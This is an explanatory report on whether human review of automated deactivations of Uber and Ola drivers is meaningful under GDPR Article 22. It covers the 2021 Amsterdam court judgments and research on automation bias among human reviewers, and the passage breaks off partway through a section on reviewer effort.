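# Human review of automated worker deactivations on platforms: real judgment or formality

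## How platforms suspend workers and what EU law asked of human review before 2021

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms such as Uber and Ola assign jobs through an app, so workers need access to their accounts to earn. Deactivation means that the platform permanently closes a worker's account. Software often starts the process by flagging accounts that look fraudulent, draw low ratings or fail an identity check. Many platforms say that staff review the software's finding before the account is closed. Since 2020, drivers and platforms have argued in European courts over whether those reviewers decide anything or only confirm what the software found.

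The BBC's 2020 news report *Uber sued by drivers over 'automated robo-firing'* illustrates how hard it is to tell from outside whether a person really reviewed a deactivation. It describes an unnamed driver who had worked for Uber for about two years and had a customer rating of 4.94 when the app stopped letting him log in. Customer support told him that Uber had deactivated his account for "fraudulent activities" and that a "specialised team" was dealing with it. He contacted the company more than 50 times over a year and a half and offered to travel to another country to meet the team. By his account, nobody told him what he had done. Uber told the BBC that it only deactivated drivers' accounts after manual review by humans.

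Both statements may be true. Someone on the specialised team may have opened the file, read the evidence and concluded that the driver was cheating, or may have seen an alert and confirmed it with a click. Customer support would have told the driver the same thing either way. Uber also reported him to Transport for London, which licenses the city's private hire drivers. The agency asked him for a written answer, then dropped the matter and let him keep his licence. That decision favours the driver but doesn't help much in judging Uber's review. The general secretary of his union, James Farrar, claimed that Uber had refused to give the agency further details for security reasons. If that happened here too, the agency had little to go on besides the driver's own word.

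The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) said it had seen well over 1,000 cases since 2018 in which Uber allegedly accused drivers wrongly and closed their accounts at once, with no right of appeal. It sued in the Netherlands, where Uber's data is based. Two of the drivers in the suit worked in London. According to the union's account in ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*, one lost their account over "irregular trips associated with fraudulent activities" and the other over software that Uber linked to manipulation of the app. The drivers denied the accusations. According to Georgetown Law Technology Review's summary of the complaint, Uber's messages held only general information and the drivers never saw any evidence.

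### From data to a closed account

Most of the sequence appears in Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a set of slides for Minnesota. Those slides, like the policies below, are mostly American and later than the lawsuit, so they are a guide to how such a process works and no proof of what happened to a British driver in 2020. (The company's page for Italy has the same identity check and the same in-app appeal, as Uber describes them there.)

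The process uses data that the app mostly holds already: trip times, GPS positions, ratings, complaints, identity documents and readings from the phone's sensors. Platforms then sort accounts with a rule or a model. A rule is enough for ratings. In Minneapolis–Saint Paul, for example, Uber required an average of at least 4.5 over a driver's last 500 ratings. Fraud is harder to define with a rule. Uber's privacy notice of September 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas's record of platform terms, describes algorithms that look for patterns "that vary significantly from typical user behavior".

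An unusual pattern justifies a closer look but is fairly weak evidence of intent. Uber's current US page, *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts*, lists "time-on-trip fraud" as one ground for deactivation and describes it as a courier's trips often taking much longer than GPS estimates and other couriers' deliveries in the same city. A courier who deliberately inflates trip times fits that description, but at first sight so does one who marks orders as delivered too late because their phone keeps losing its connection.

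When an account matches the rule or the pattern, the software flags a possible violation. Uber may then place the account on temporary hold while it investigates. The hold stops the worker's income, possibly before any person has looked at the case. The Dutch data protection authority later treated such suspensions as automated decisions in their own right, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, its French counterpart.

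Next comes the reviewer, the employee or contractor who decides whether the flag leads to suspension or deactivation. Uber's wording in the Minnesota slides is worth reading slowly. Human reviewers are "an extra layer of protection", and the "vast majority" of decisions on account access involve them. The promise covers every case in only two places: support agents manually review all consumer reports, and nobody loses access over a safety report without a human review. On fraud, the US page refers to "automated and manual systems, including reviews by fraud specialists". A specialist who sees every case would fit that sentence, and so would a specialist who sees some of them. (In August 2026 the company did claim full coverage for permanent deactivation over suspected fraud, in a statement that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m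 over automated suspensions* reproduced.)

How much a reviewer could add depends heavily on what triggered the suspension. A failed face check is easy to review. The app asks for a live selfie, and software compares it with a stored photo. According to ADCU, Uber introduced the system in March 2020, and workers faced dismissal if the two did not match. A person who sees both pictures can form an independent opinion in seconds and allow for a new beard or bad light.

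A deactivation for low ratings leaves a human reviewer almost nothing to examine. In the Minnesota slides, a driver gets warnings when their average nears the threshold and is suspended when it falls below. The driver then takes a course and gets a few more trips to recover, and is permanently deactivated if the average stays too low. No reviewer appears in that sequence. Uber describes using rules to filter out unfair ratings: it excludes those from abusive riders and those that complain about price, traffic or the map.

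Reviewers have more evidence to consider when a customer complains. Agents may ask for additional information, and Uber says it may check a report of dangerous driving against the phone's sensor data. Uber also sets the standard of proof. It requires neither conclusive evidence nor corroboration for reports of sexual assault, so a reviewer who closes a driver's account on the passenger's report alone may be applying the policy carefully. Someone who saw only the outcomes could easily conclude that the reviewer was inattentive.

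Suspected fraud is harder to review than the other grounds for suspension. The evidence is a pattern across many trips, the software has already classified that pattern, and usually only the worker knows the innocent explanation, if there is one. Uber does not describe in its slides what a fraud reviewer sees. To have grounds for disagreeing with the flag, a reviewer would need more than a score and a category, such as the trip records, the account's history and the driver's explanation.

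The worker then gets a message. Uber promises to give the reason "whenever possible", but on its US page it makes an exception where specifics would put other users at risk. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), a driver has 30 days to request an appeal and may send a written statement, dashcam video, audio recordings or police reports. Uber answers within 14 days unless circumstances outside its control require longer.

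### Why drivers turned to data protection law

A dismissed employee can usually ask a court or tribunal to decide whether the employer had a good enough reason. Platforms treat most of their workers as self-employed, and dismissal law gives the self-employed little protection. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes deactivation in the United States as the algorithmic firing of contractors who lack protection against unfair dismissal. Seattle passed the first American ordinance against unwarranted deactivation of drivers in 2020, but it did not take effect until July 2021.

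In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers and not self-employed, as Computer Weekly's *Uber drivers strike over pay issues and unfair dismissal claims* recounts. The ruling still did not let them claim unfair dismissal, because "worker" is a middle category in British law that brings the minimum wage and holiday pay but not that right.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such threshold. It protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, whatever their contract calls them, and checking a driver for fraud requires processing the driver's data. The regulation also entitles people to information, which mattered a good deal to drivers who did not know what they were accused of.

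### What Articles 22 and 15 provide

Three paragraphs of Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) are relevant here.

- Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- Article 22(2) lifts that rule in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.
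- Article 22(3) attaches conditions where the company relies on the contract or on consent. It must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's data protection authorities issued joint guidelines on these provisions in 2018. They read the first paragraph as a general prohibition, which binds a company whether or not anyone invokes it. They listed the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect, and counted decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity or affect their finances among those with similarly significant effects. Permanent deactivation fits these descriptions fairly easily. A hold of a few hours is more arguable, because the authorities said the effects must be serious enough to be worthy of attention and gave prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of that.

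Under Article 15(1)(h), a person may ask whether automated decision-making covered by Article 22 exists and, "at least in those cases", obtain meaningful information about its logic and expected consequences. The authorities took this to mean the criteria and their general weight, rather than the full algorithm, in enough detail for the person to challenge the outcome.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision that a person really takes falls outside it. The company then needs none of the three exceptions and does not have to provide human intervention under Article 22(3). It also has a good argument that it need not explain the logic involved, though the worker keeps the ordinary right to a copy of their personal data. A platform that admitted to full automation would have to show, for instance, that automation was necessary for the contract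 and that no less intrusive method would do. A company therefore gains a lot by having a human in the process, and the dispute is about what that human does.

To show that the review was a formality, a driver needs to know how the flag arose and what the reviewer did with it. But the clearest right to an explanation of the logic applies only once the decision counts as automated, which is what the driver is trying to prove.

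### What counts as human involvement

The authorities' draft guidance said that a company cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017), by the campaign group Privacy International, welcomed that statement. The final text kept it and set a test for human oversight, which must be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. This report calls review that meets this standard "meaningful human intervention".

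Under the guidelines, for example, a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. If a person instead reviews what is in effect a recommendation from software, and takes account of other factors before making the final decision, the decision is no longer solely automated. The authorities also told companies to record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of risky processing). An outsider could start by asking for that record to find out what the reviewers do.

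Much ordinary office work falls between the two examples. Privacy International had asked for firmer guidance on such cases, citing the draft's contrast between a loan officer who grants or refuses a loan based on an automated profile and an algorithm that decides by itself. A fraud reviewer who reads a risk score, finds it plausible and closes the account is in a similar position to that loan officer. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, thought that Article 22 arguably does not cover a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, though it does cover employees who rubber-stamp such recommendations. They asked for case law to clarify the boundary. There was hardly any at the time, and many scholars, including these three, had expected the provisions to remain a dead letter.

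In nominal review, a person formally approves the outcome without the time, evidence, authority or inclination to change it. Lawyers were already being asked whether this was enough. Mondaq's *Profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* says that a company cannot get round the restrictions on automated decisions by having a human "nominally supervise" them.

The 2018 test directly covers the reviewer's authority and the evidence the reviewer considers. An outsider with access could check the first in the company's procedures and the second in the case file. The authorities set no minimum time per case, so it is harder to check whether a reviewer spent long enough. Willingness to overrule the software is harder still to check. A reviewer with full powers and a complete file may still accept the software's decision out of habit, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This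 would show only across many decisions, and even then a reviewer who almost never reverses a flag might simply be working with accurate software.

### Review before the decision and review on appeal

A human can review a deactivation before the decision or on appeal, and the legal effect differs. Review before the decision determines whether Article 22(1) applies. Review on appeal comes after the account has closed, and Article 22(3) requires it as a safeguard when a company has lawfully automated the decision under the contract or consent exception. Even an excellent appeal does not turn an automated deactivation into a human one, so the company still needs one of the exceptions.

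A reviewer who acts before the decision has the platform's evidence and often nothing from the worker, who may not know that a case exists. An appeal reviewer can hear the worker's side, but by then the account is closed and the burden of proof has shifted to the worker. In the Minnesota slides, Uber listed three grounds for overturning a deactivation: an error in the process, evidence that a customer was abusing the complaints system, and "new and relevant" material that proves innocence. A worker who knows only that the accusation is "fraud" will struggle to find material that disproves it.

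Reversals on appeal are ambiguous for the same reason. A Somali community organisation in Minnesota had submitted 51 cases to Uber by September 2023, and Uber reactivated around 12% of the drivers, or about six people. Some of them may have had new evidence that earlier reviewers couldn't have seen. In other cases, the first reviewer may have missed something already in the file, and only those reversals would count against the original review.

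Oddly, the driver with the 4.94 rating had no right under Article 22 to contest his deactivation before a human if a genuine review had come before it. If the review was nominal, Uber needed one of the exceptions and, under the contract or consent exception, owed him that right. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer in Amsterdam, argued that Uber was using algorithms to decide about fraud, so it needed a legal ground and had to let drivers object. But a person can still make the decision after an algorithm raises the flag, and Uber said its specialist team had reviewed every one of the claimants' cases by hand.

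## The Amsterdam judgments of 2021 on Uber and Ola

On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases that drivers had brought with ADCU's support. In one, four drivers contested Uber's decision to deactivate them for fraud. In the other two, drivers asked Uber and Ola, an Indian company with a similar app, for the personal data the companies held on them. A month later the court published a fourth ruling, which ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers.

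The claimants in the March cases were drivers from the UK and one from Portugal, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who co-founded ADCU and had just won the Supreme Court case on worker status, led the group. The drivers wanted Worker Info Exchange, which Farrar directed, to become a data trust where they would pool the data platforms held on them for a union to use in collective bargaining, according to a TechCrunch report reposted by DP Tribune. They sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The defendant in the Ola case was also a Dutch company, Ola Netherlands B.V.

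### Uber's account of its fraud review

The deactivation case has the official number ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1018, although WageIndicator's *March 2021* lists it under 1019, the number of the Ola judgment. The four drivers argued that Uber had taken solely automated decisions about them and had not told them enough about its reasons. Uber replied that its staff had taken the decisions. *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG* (Zwenne, 2022), a set of slides for a law course, quotes in Dutch the court's summary of Uber's procedure, which comes down to five steps.

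1. Software looks for signs of fraud and alerts a specialised group of employees, the Risk team.
2. Depending on how serious the activity is or how long it has lasted, either the driver gets a warning or a member of the team investigates.
3. The investigator follows internal protocols, which list indicators for various kinds of fraud. They must analyse the signals and the circumstances to confirm fraud or rule it out, and they also use whatever else they consider relevant from knowledge and experience.
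4. If the investigator finds a consistent pattern of fraud, the team can deactivate the account, but only if two employees agree.
5. If the two reach different conclusions, a third employee investigates.

More details emerged on appeal. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* names the software as ERAF and describes dozens of rules for detecting many types of fraud. The Risk team worked from Kraków, Poland, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, and Uber claimed that one or more of its members had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it. Rules are in principle easier to review than a statistical score. If the software shows which rule an account broke, a reviewer can check whether the account did break it and whether there might be an innocent reason.

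As described, this is a serious procedure that fits the 2018 test for meaningful human intervention rather well. The reviewers have the authority to clear a driver, they must look at the facts as well as the signal, and no single employee can close an account. A court that believed this description had little reason to call the result solely automated.

How much protection the second employee adds depends on whether the two judge independently, which is unclear from the court's summary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer wrongly confirms one false flag in ten. If they judge separately, both will confirm one false flag in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's conclusion and follows it, the rate stays at one in ten. If the third reviewer breaks ties, as TechCrunch presumed, two votes out of three are enough to deactivate, and the rate for independent reviewers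 rises to nearly three in a hundred. The reviewers also share the same protocols and data, so adding colleagues will not help much if a protocol treats some innocent habit as a sign of fraud.

The five steps do not include the driver's explanation. Uber told the court that a fraud signal blocks the driver's access to the app until the driver contacts an employee, so it evidently expected some contact. But the summary lists no duty to ask the driver about the suspicion or to pass the answer on to the Risk team. According to BDK Advokati, the drivers argued that Uber had not let them express their views or contest the decision.

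### Why the court accepted the account

The drivers argued that the decisions were automated, but the court accepted Uber's description of how its team worked because they did not contest it. Gellert and colleagues explain that an uncontested statement counts as proven in Dutch civil procedure. Without evidence to the contrary, the judges wrote, "the court will assume that the explanation provided by Uber is correct" (machine translation carried by DP Tribune).

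So the evidence for human review was the company's own description of it. Uber did add an explanation for each of the four terminations. In one of them, which dated back to 2018, it said that the driver had used software to see a passenger's destination before accepting the trip, so that he could pick the more expensive ones. Uber warned him, he did it again a few days later, and after another investigation it closed his account. (Uber has since started to show drivers the destination in advance.)

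Human review is quite plausible in a case like that, where there is a record of both a warning and a repeated act. But software alone could also have sent the warning at the first detection and closed the account at the second, and Uber's chronology fits either version. To determine which happened, the court would have needed evidence from the reviewers themselves, such as their case notes or testimony from one of them. According to the press and legal commentators, it relied on Uber's explanation instead.

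Because the drivers invoked Article 22, they had to prove that Uber had made solely automated decisions about them. The court concluded only that this had not become apparent. Uber's spokesperson told the press that the court had "confirmed that Uber's processes have meaningful human involvement", which is a generous reading of the judgment. The judges accepted that people had reviewed these four cases, but they relied on an account that nobody in the courtroom had challenged, and they did not examine how the Risk team treated drivers in general.

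The judges did find one step without any human involvement, inferring from Uber's explanation that the software automatically blocks a driver's access after a fraud signal. They held that Article 22 did not cover this block because it had no long-term or lasting effect. Here too they relied on Uber's description, which said that access returned once the driver had contacted an employee. The length of a block therefore depends on how fast a driver can reach someone and what that person does next. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority came to the opposite conclusion about temporary blocks. CNIL reports that its reason was that a driver with a blocked account cannot earn.

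### What Uber had to disclose

The drivers had also asked for the logic behind the decisions. The court refused because it had found no automated decision to explain. But it ordered Uber to give two of the four drivers the personal data on which Uber had based their deactivation. Uber had never told these two drivers which specific acts it considered fraudulent, and the court found that the drivers could not check what data had led to the decision.

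Uber objected that such information would teach drivers how to get around its fraud detection. This concern is reasonable in general, since a rule that flags an account after a certain number of suspicious cancellations, for example, becomes much less useful once every driver knows the number. But the judges did not think the concern outweighed the drivers' right to see their own data in this case. They gave Uber two months and set no penalty for missing the deadline, because they trusted the company to comply voluntarily. They also rejected the drivers' claims for compensation.

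With the data, these two drivers could at least test the accusation. If the file listed a trip as never having taken place, for example, a driver might have a message from the passenger that showed otherwise. They would learn less about the review, because a driver could find that the accusation was wrong and still not know whether a reviewer had studied the file for an hour or approved it unread.

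The court found that Uber had left two drivers unable to check the basis of its decisions, yet it held against them that they had not contested Uber's description of the process. These are different matters, since the first concerns the data about a driver and the second the work of a team, but the drivers depended on Uber for information about both.

### The Uber data access case

In the second case against Uber, drivers asked for a much wider range of data. According to Gellert and colleagues, the drivers wanted to prove that they were Uber's employees, partly by showing how much its software controlled them. The court did not object to this purpose or to the plan for a data trust. Uber and Ola had argued that the requests abused the right of access, but the judges disagreed.

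The judges still rejected most of the drivers' requests. They found many too general or too poorly explained, and refused some to protect passengers' privacy. Uber had to hand over the individual ratings passengers had given, in anonymous form. It could keep supplying data as PDFs, although a union analysing thousands of trips would much prefer a spreadsheet.

Uber did not have to give the drivers its staff's notes about them, or its tags and reports. This is probably the most important refusal in the three judgments for anyone who wants to know what reviewers do. A note recording what an employee checked, and why they believed or disbelieved a driver, is about the best evidence of judgment that a platform is likely to have. A file containing only a tag would also be useful to the driver, because it might mean that the review was a formality.

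The drivers in this case argued that Uber had provided too little concrete information about its anti-fraud process and had not demonstrated any meaningful human intervention. The four drivers in the deactivation case had not contested Uber's description of its review. The judges did not test the new argument. They wrote that these applicants, unlike the four deactivated drivers, had not explained that Uber had found them guilty of fraud, so it was unclear which decisions they meant.

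The drivers also wanted to know how Uber allocates rides and sets prices. Uber agreed that software does this, but denied that it affects drivers enough to fall under Article 22. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court agreed with Uber, finding that matching drivers with passengers has some influence on the contract but not a significant effect. The foundation WIE International has since argued, in a 2026 collective claim, that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation violate Article 22.

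### Ola's deductions and its fraud score

Three drivers brought the case against Ola, which UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* (2021) lists as C/13/689705 / HA RK 20-258. Ola's system imposed "penalties and deductions", taking money off a driver's earnings if it classified a ride as invalid. The judges held that this was a solely automated decision under Article 22 and that Ola had to explain it.

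The judges based their ruling on the Ola deductions on two findings. No person was significantly involved in the deductions, so the decision was solely automated. The deductions also affected the driver significantly, because they changed what the driver was entitled to under the agreement with Ola. As reported, this reasoning depended on the driver's contractual rights, not the size of the deduction. It is hard to reconcile with the Uber judgment of the same day, which found no significant effect when a platform temporarily locked a driver out of all rides after a fraud signal, even though withholding payment for a single ride was enough in the Ola case. The judges could argue that a deduction is permanent and a block is temporary, but a driver doesn't get back the hours lost during a block.

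The judges ordered Ola to give the drivers the main assessment criteria and explain their role in the decision, so that the drivers could understand why Ola had deducted money and check whether it was right to do so. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a court in Europe had recognised such a right to an explanation. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said the judgment was the first he knew of to find that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Gellert and colleagues pointed out that this finding probably also meant Ola had to offer human intervention to drivers who contested a deduction.

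Ola also calculated a "fraud probability score" for its drivers. The court ruled that the score was personal data, so Ola had to give drivers access to the data it had used to create it. Ola had to explain the logic only for the deductions. The judges found that the other systems the drivers had named, including those that detect irregularities and build earnings profiles, had some influence on drivers, but they saw no proof of a legal or similarly significant effect.

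This distinction is harder to apply to a fraud score than to a deduction, because the effect of a score depends on how staff use it. A score that nobody acts on does no harm, but if an employee closes every account above 90, the score more or less determines the outcome and the employee only carries it out. The drivers could not easily show how Ola's staff used the scores, and the court did not make Ola explain it. In 2023 the appeal court did count fraud probability scores as automated decision-making, according to a statement that TaxiPoint quoted.

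Accounts of the Ola ruling differ widely, depending on what each author expected of it. Farrar, quoted in TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*, called the outcome of the March cases "a giant leap forward". *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers*, a summary by the EU agency Eurofound, stresses that the judges rejected the request for all personal data as too general. The court ordered Ola to disclose more than it had before, but much less than the drivers had asked for.

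### The default judgment

The six drivers won their case by default because Uber never appeared. Five of them were UK drivers, as Butler reported in *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (2021). The court gave its judgment on 24 February 2021 (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:1415), two weeks before the March ruling, and published it on 14 April. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) dates the order to the day of publication, which makes it look as if the judges changed their minds after the March ruling.

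The judges ruled that Uber's decisions about the six drivers were solely automated, and annulled those decisions. Uber had to restore the drivers' accounts within one week of being served the judgment. Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing* reports a fine of €5,000 for each day of delay and more than €100,000 in compensation for the drivers. Uber also had to pay €3,536.89 in costs.

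The wording of the order suggests that the judges examined little. It covers Uber's decisions about the alleged breach of its terms "and/or" the alleged fraud "and/or" the end of the contract "and/or" the deactivation of the accounts. If the judges had looked into how Uber reached these decisions, they would probably have said which ones the software had made. They seem to have granted the claim as the drivers' lawyer had drafted it, which is roughly what one expects when the defendant does not appear in court.

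Uber said it had learned of the case only a week before because ADCU's representatives had not followed the proper procedure, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. Ekker replied that bailiffs had served the papers on the company. Uber's spokesperson called the judgment "automatic and not considered" and noted that the same court had found for Uber on similar issues a few weeks later. The drivers had similarly complained that Uber deactivated them automatically, without hearing their side. Uber said it would ask a court to set the judgment aside. It is unclear whether a court did so, or whether the six drivers returned to the app.

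ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) describes the case of one dismissed driver, Abdifatah Abdalla. Uber accused him of sharing his account after the app detected two attempts to access it from devices far apart. He denied it. The attempts were a good reason to investigate, since an unlicensed driver is a real danger to passengers, but they could also mean that someone was trying to break into his account. A reviewer would want to know whether both attempts had succeeded and whether anyone had used the second device to take passengers.

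Abdalla had also lost his licence from Transport for London. In April 2021 a magistrates' court in the City of London ordered the agency to give it back, and the chair of the bench criticised the agency for accepting Uber's evidence without investigating the dismissal, as UNLEASH (2021) reported. The magistrates ruled on the licence, so their order doesn't settle whether anyone at Uber had properly reviewed the case.

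Zwenne's slides present the default judgment as an example of automated decision-making and the March ruling as an example of meaningful human intervention. The two rulings work well for teaching the legal categories but are poor evidence of what Uber's reviewers did. Nobody appeared in February to contradict the drivers, who in turn did not dispute Uber's description of its review in March. The same court reached opposite results about the same company within about two weeks without having to test the facts in either case.

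### Objections to the March ruling

ADCU objected that the court had "unduly put the burden of proof on workers", who now had to show that a decision was automated before they could demand transparency about it. The union also objected to drivers having to specify which data they wanted when only Uber and Ola knew what data the companies held. Pitane Blue reported that the unions also complained that self-employed drivers had no opportunity to defend themselves against a possible deactivation.

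The GDPR's accountability principle offers some support for the union's position, because it requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it processes personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. If Uber relies on human review to stay outside Article 22, it seems fair to expect Uber to prove that the review is real. If it is, proving it would take little effort, since Uber has the protocols, knows which employees handled a case and could say how often the second reviewer disagreed with the first. A driver has much less evidence than Uber, only a message about fraud and perhaps the name of someone in customer support.

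In the court's defence, judges in a civil case examine the facts that the parties dispute. The drivers had a lawyer, and they could have denied that the Risk team worked as Uber claimed, or asked to question one of its members. Even just demanding proof might have changed the case, because Uber's description would no longer have counted as undisputed. Still, a rule that treats silence as agreement works best when both sides know the facts, and here only Uber knew them. On appeal in 2023, the judges looked for proof of the human review and found that Uber had not supplied it.

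Gellert and colleagues did not share the union's criticism. They thought the deactivation case was clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions. But that conclusion depends on the same undisputed description, and two employees can rubber-stamp a flag as easily as one. Uber had told the court what its protocols required of the Risk team. The drivers objected that the court took this as proof of what the team had actually done in their cases.

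## What research shows about people who check machine flags

Uber requires two employees to agree before it closes an account, much as hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse took cues from the first, and checks of that kind did not significantly reduce medication errors.

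*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the second check of medication "performative at best". One nurse asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is reasonable on most days, and a fraud reviewer who has just confirmed forty correct flags in a row has the same reason not to look closely at the next one.

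Sharing a task can also make each person do less of it. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people verified automated decisions in a chemical plant. They checked less in pairs than alone, and in one experiment the two together checked no more than a single person did. (Those pairs worked at the same time. Uber's reviewers may have worked one after the other, so the comparison is loose.)

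Written protocols don't guarantee that people follow them, either. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff simulated giving an opioid and completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps. Uber's protocol and its use of a second employee are useful, but neither shows that anyone formed an independent opinion.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Both of Uber's reviewers also began with a flag from software, which exposed them to automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias, in which people either overlook a problem because the system did not report it or act on a report that is wrong. Reviewers of deactivations mostly risk acting on a wrong report, since they see only the accounts that software has flagged.

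Wrong suggestions from a machine can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The radiologists could see each image and had the authority to disagree. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced ones 45.5%, down from 82.3%.

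Anchoring works a little differently, in that a person starts from a number they have seen and adjusts too little from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who gave participants a defendant's case file with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, because they anchored on it. A reviewer may read every page of a file and still be anchored. Suppose a courier's deliveries often stop for ten minutes in the same street. Without a score on the screen, the reviewer might think of roadworks, but with a fraud score of 92, the same stops look like the courier is stalling to be paid for more time.

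Other studies find much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support and changed their first judgment to follow the software in 67 of them. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The study reports automation bias of about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include every case in which the software was right and this mistake was impossible. The radiologists' figures cover only wrong suggestions, which partly explains why they look so much worse.

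*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias in 9.0% of a sample of the general public and in 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Training may explain the difference, but so may the academy's selection of cadets. The cadets were no more willing than the public to follow correct advice.

The kind of participant seems to matter a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Platform reviewers resemble the experts in that they know the work well and do it for a living, but a reviewer whose manager counts closed cases per hour has much the same incentive to finish quickly as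 the online workers.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts most closely resemble what Uber's Risk team did. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied three analysts who reviewed payments for an online retailer. The retailer's software gave each payment a risk score and sent the uncertain cases to the analysts. In the experiment, they first judged 200 payments using only the transaction data, then 200 others using the score as well.

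When the analysts had the score, they spent 45 seconds on each payment instead of 60, and their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The evidence for the drop in accuracy is fairly weak (p = 0.08), but it suggests that a score can make experienced people worse at a job they already find hard.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran a new experiment with the same three analysts and got the opposite result. They used 500 payments per condition, kept fraud at its real share of 15%, and let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague. Seeing the score cut the average review time from 79 to 51 seconds and raised accuracy from 77% to 82%. The analysts also blocked fewer honest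 customers, 12% instead of 19%.

Part of the gain may come from practice, because the analysts always worked without the score first. The earlier experiment's artificial half-and-half mix of honest and fraudulent payments may also have misled people used to seeing mostly honest ones. With three participants, it is hard to say more than that a score speeds analysts up and may raise or lower their accuracy.

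Even with the score, 58% of the payments that the analysts declined in the second experiment were legitimate. The analysts were professionals who had the addresses, the purchase, the device and the account's history on screen, so their review was more than a formality. Drivers therefore have reason to want more than a genuine review, since reviewers who exercise real judgment can still be wrong.

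### What the case file contains

If the file holds only the pattern that set off the flag, a reviewer has little basis for disagreeing, and even a careful second reading will tend to produce the same answer. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the software and the analysts were picking up the same signals, so the score gave the analysts little new information. Similarly, a person reviewing deactivations adds little to the software's decision unless they have information the software lacked.

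At the retailer, the senior analyst could find out more, for instance by phoning the customer. But analysts referred only 2.2% of payments to the senior analyst when they could see the score, compared with 5.9% when they couldn't. The score made them more confident, and so less likely to start the one step that could bring in the customer's side. For a driver whose innocent explanation isn't in the trip data, that step would matter most.

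Pointing reviewers to relevant evidence can help them recognise false alarms. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested a tool for people who investigate alerts about computer intrusions. Without the tool, participants recognised none of the false alarms. With a version that pointed them to the relevant features of an alert, they recognised 53.8%, but with an iterative version they again recognised none. These percentages are consistent with 13 people judging one false alarm each, so the whole improvement may come from seven people.

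Showing reviewers why the software raised a flag may not improve their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested three common methods that list the features behind a score, and none improved the analysts' decisions. Lists of random features, or of irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address, produced much the same results. The real explanations did make the analysts feel better informed. With one method, they were sure of their decision 36% of the time, against 24% with the score alone and 12% with neither a score nor an explanation. A platform's reviewers could therefore say that detailed reasons for every flag helped them, without catching any more mistakes.

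### Effort, time and the price of a mistake

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested what happens when rejecting a suggestion takes more work than accepting it. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Everyone could accept a figure with a click, but half had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one.

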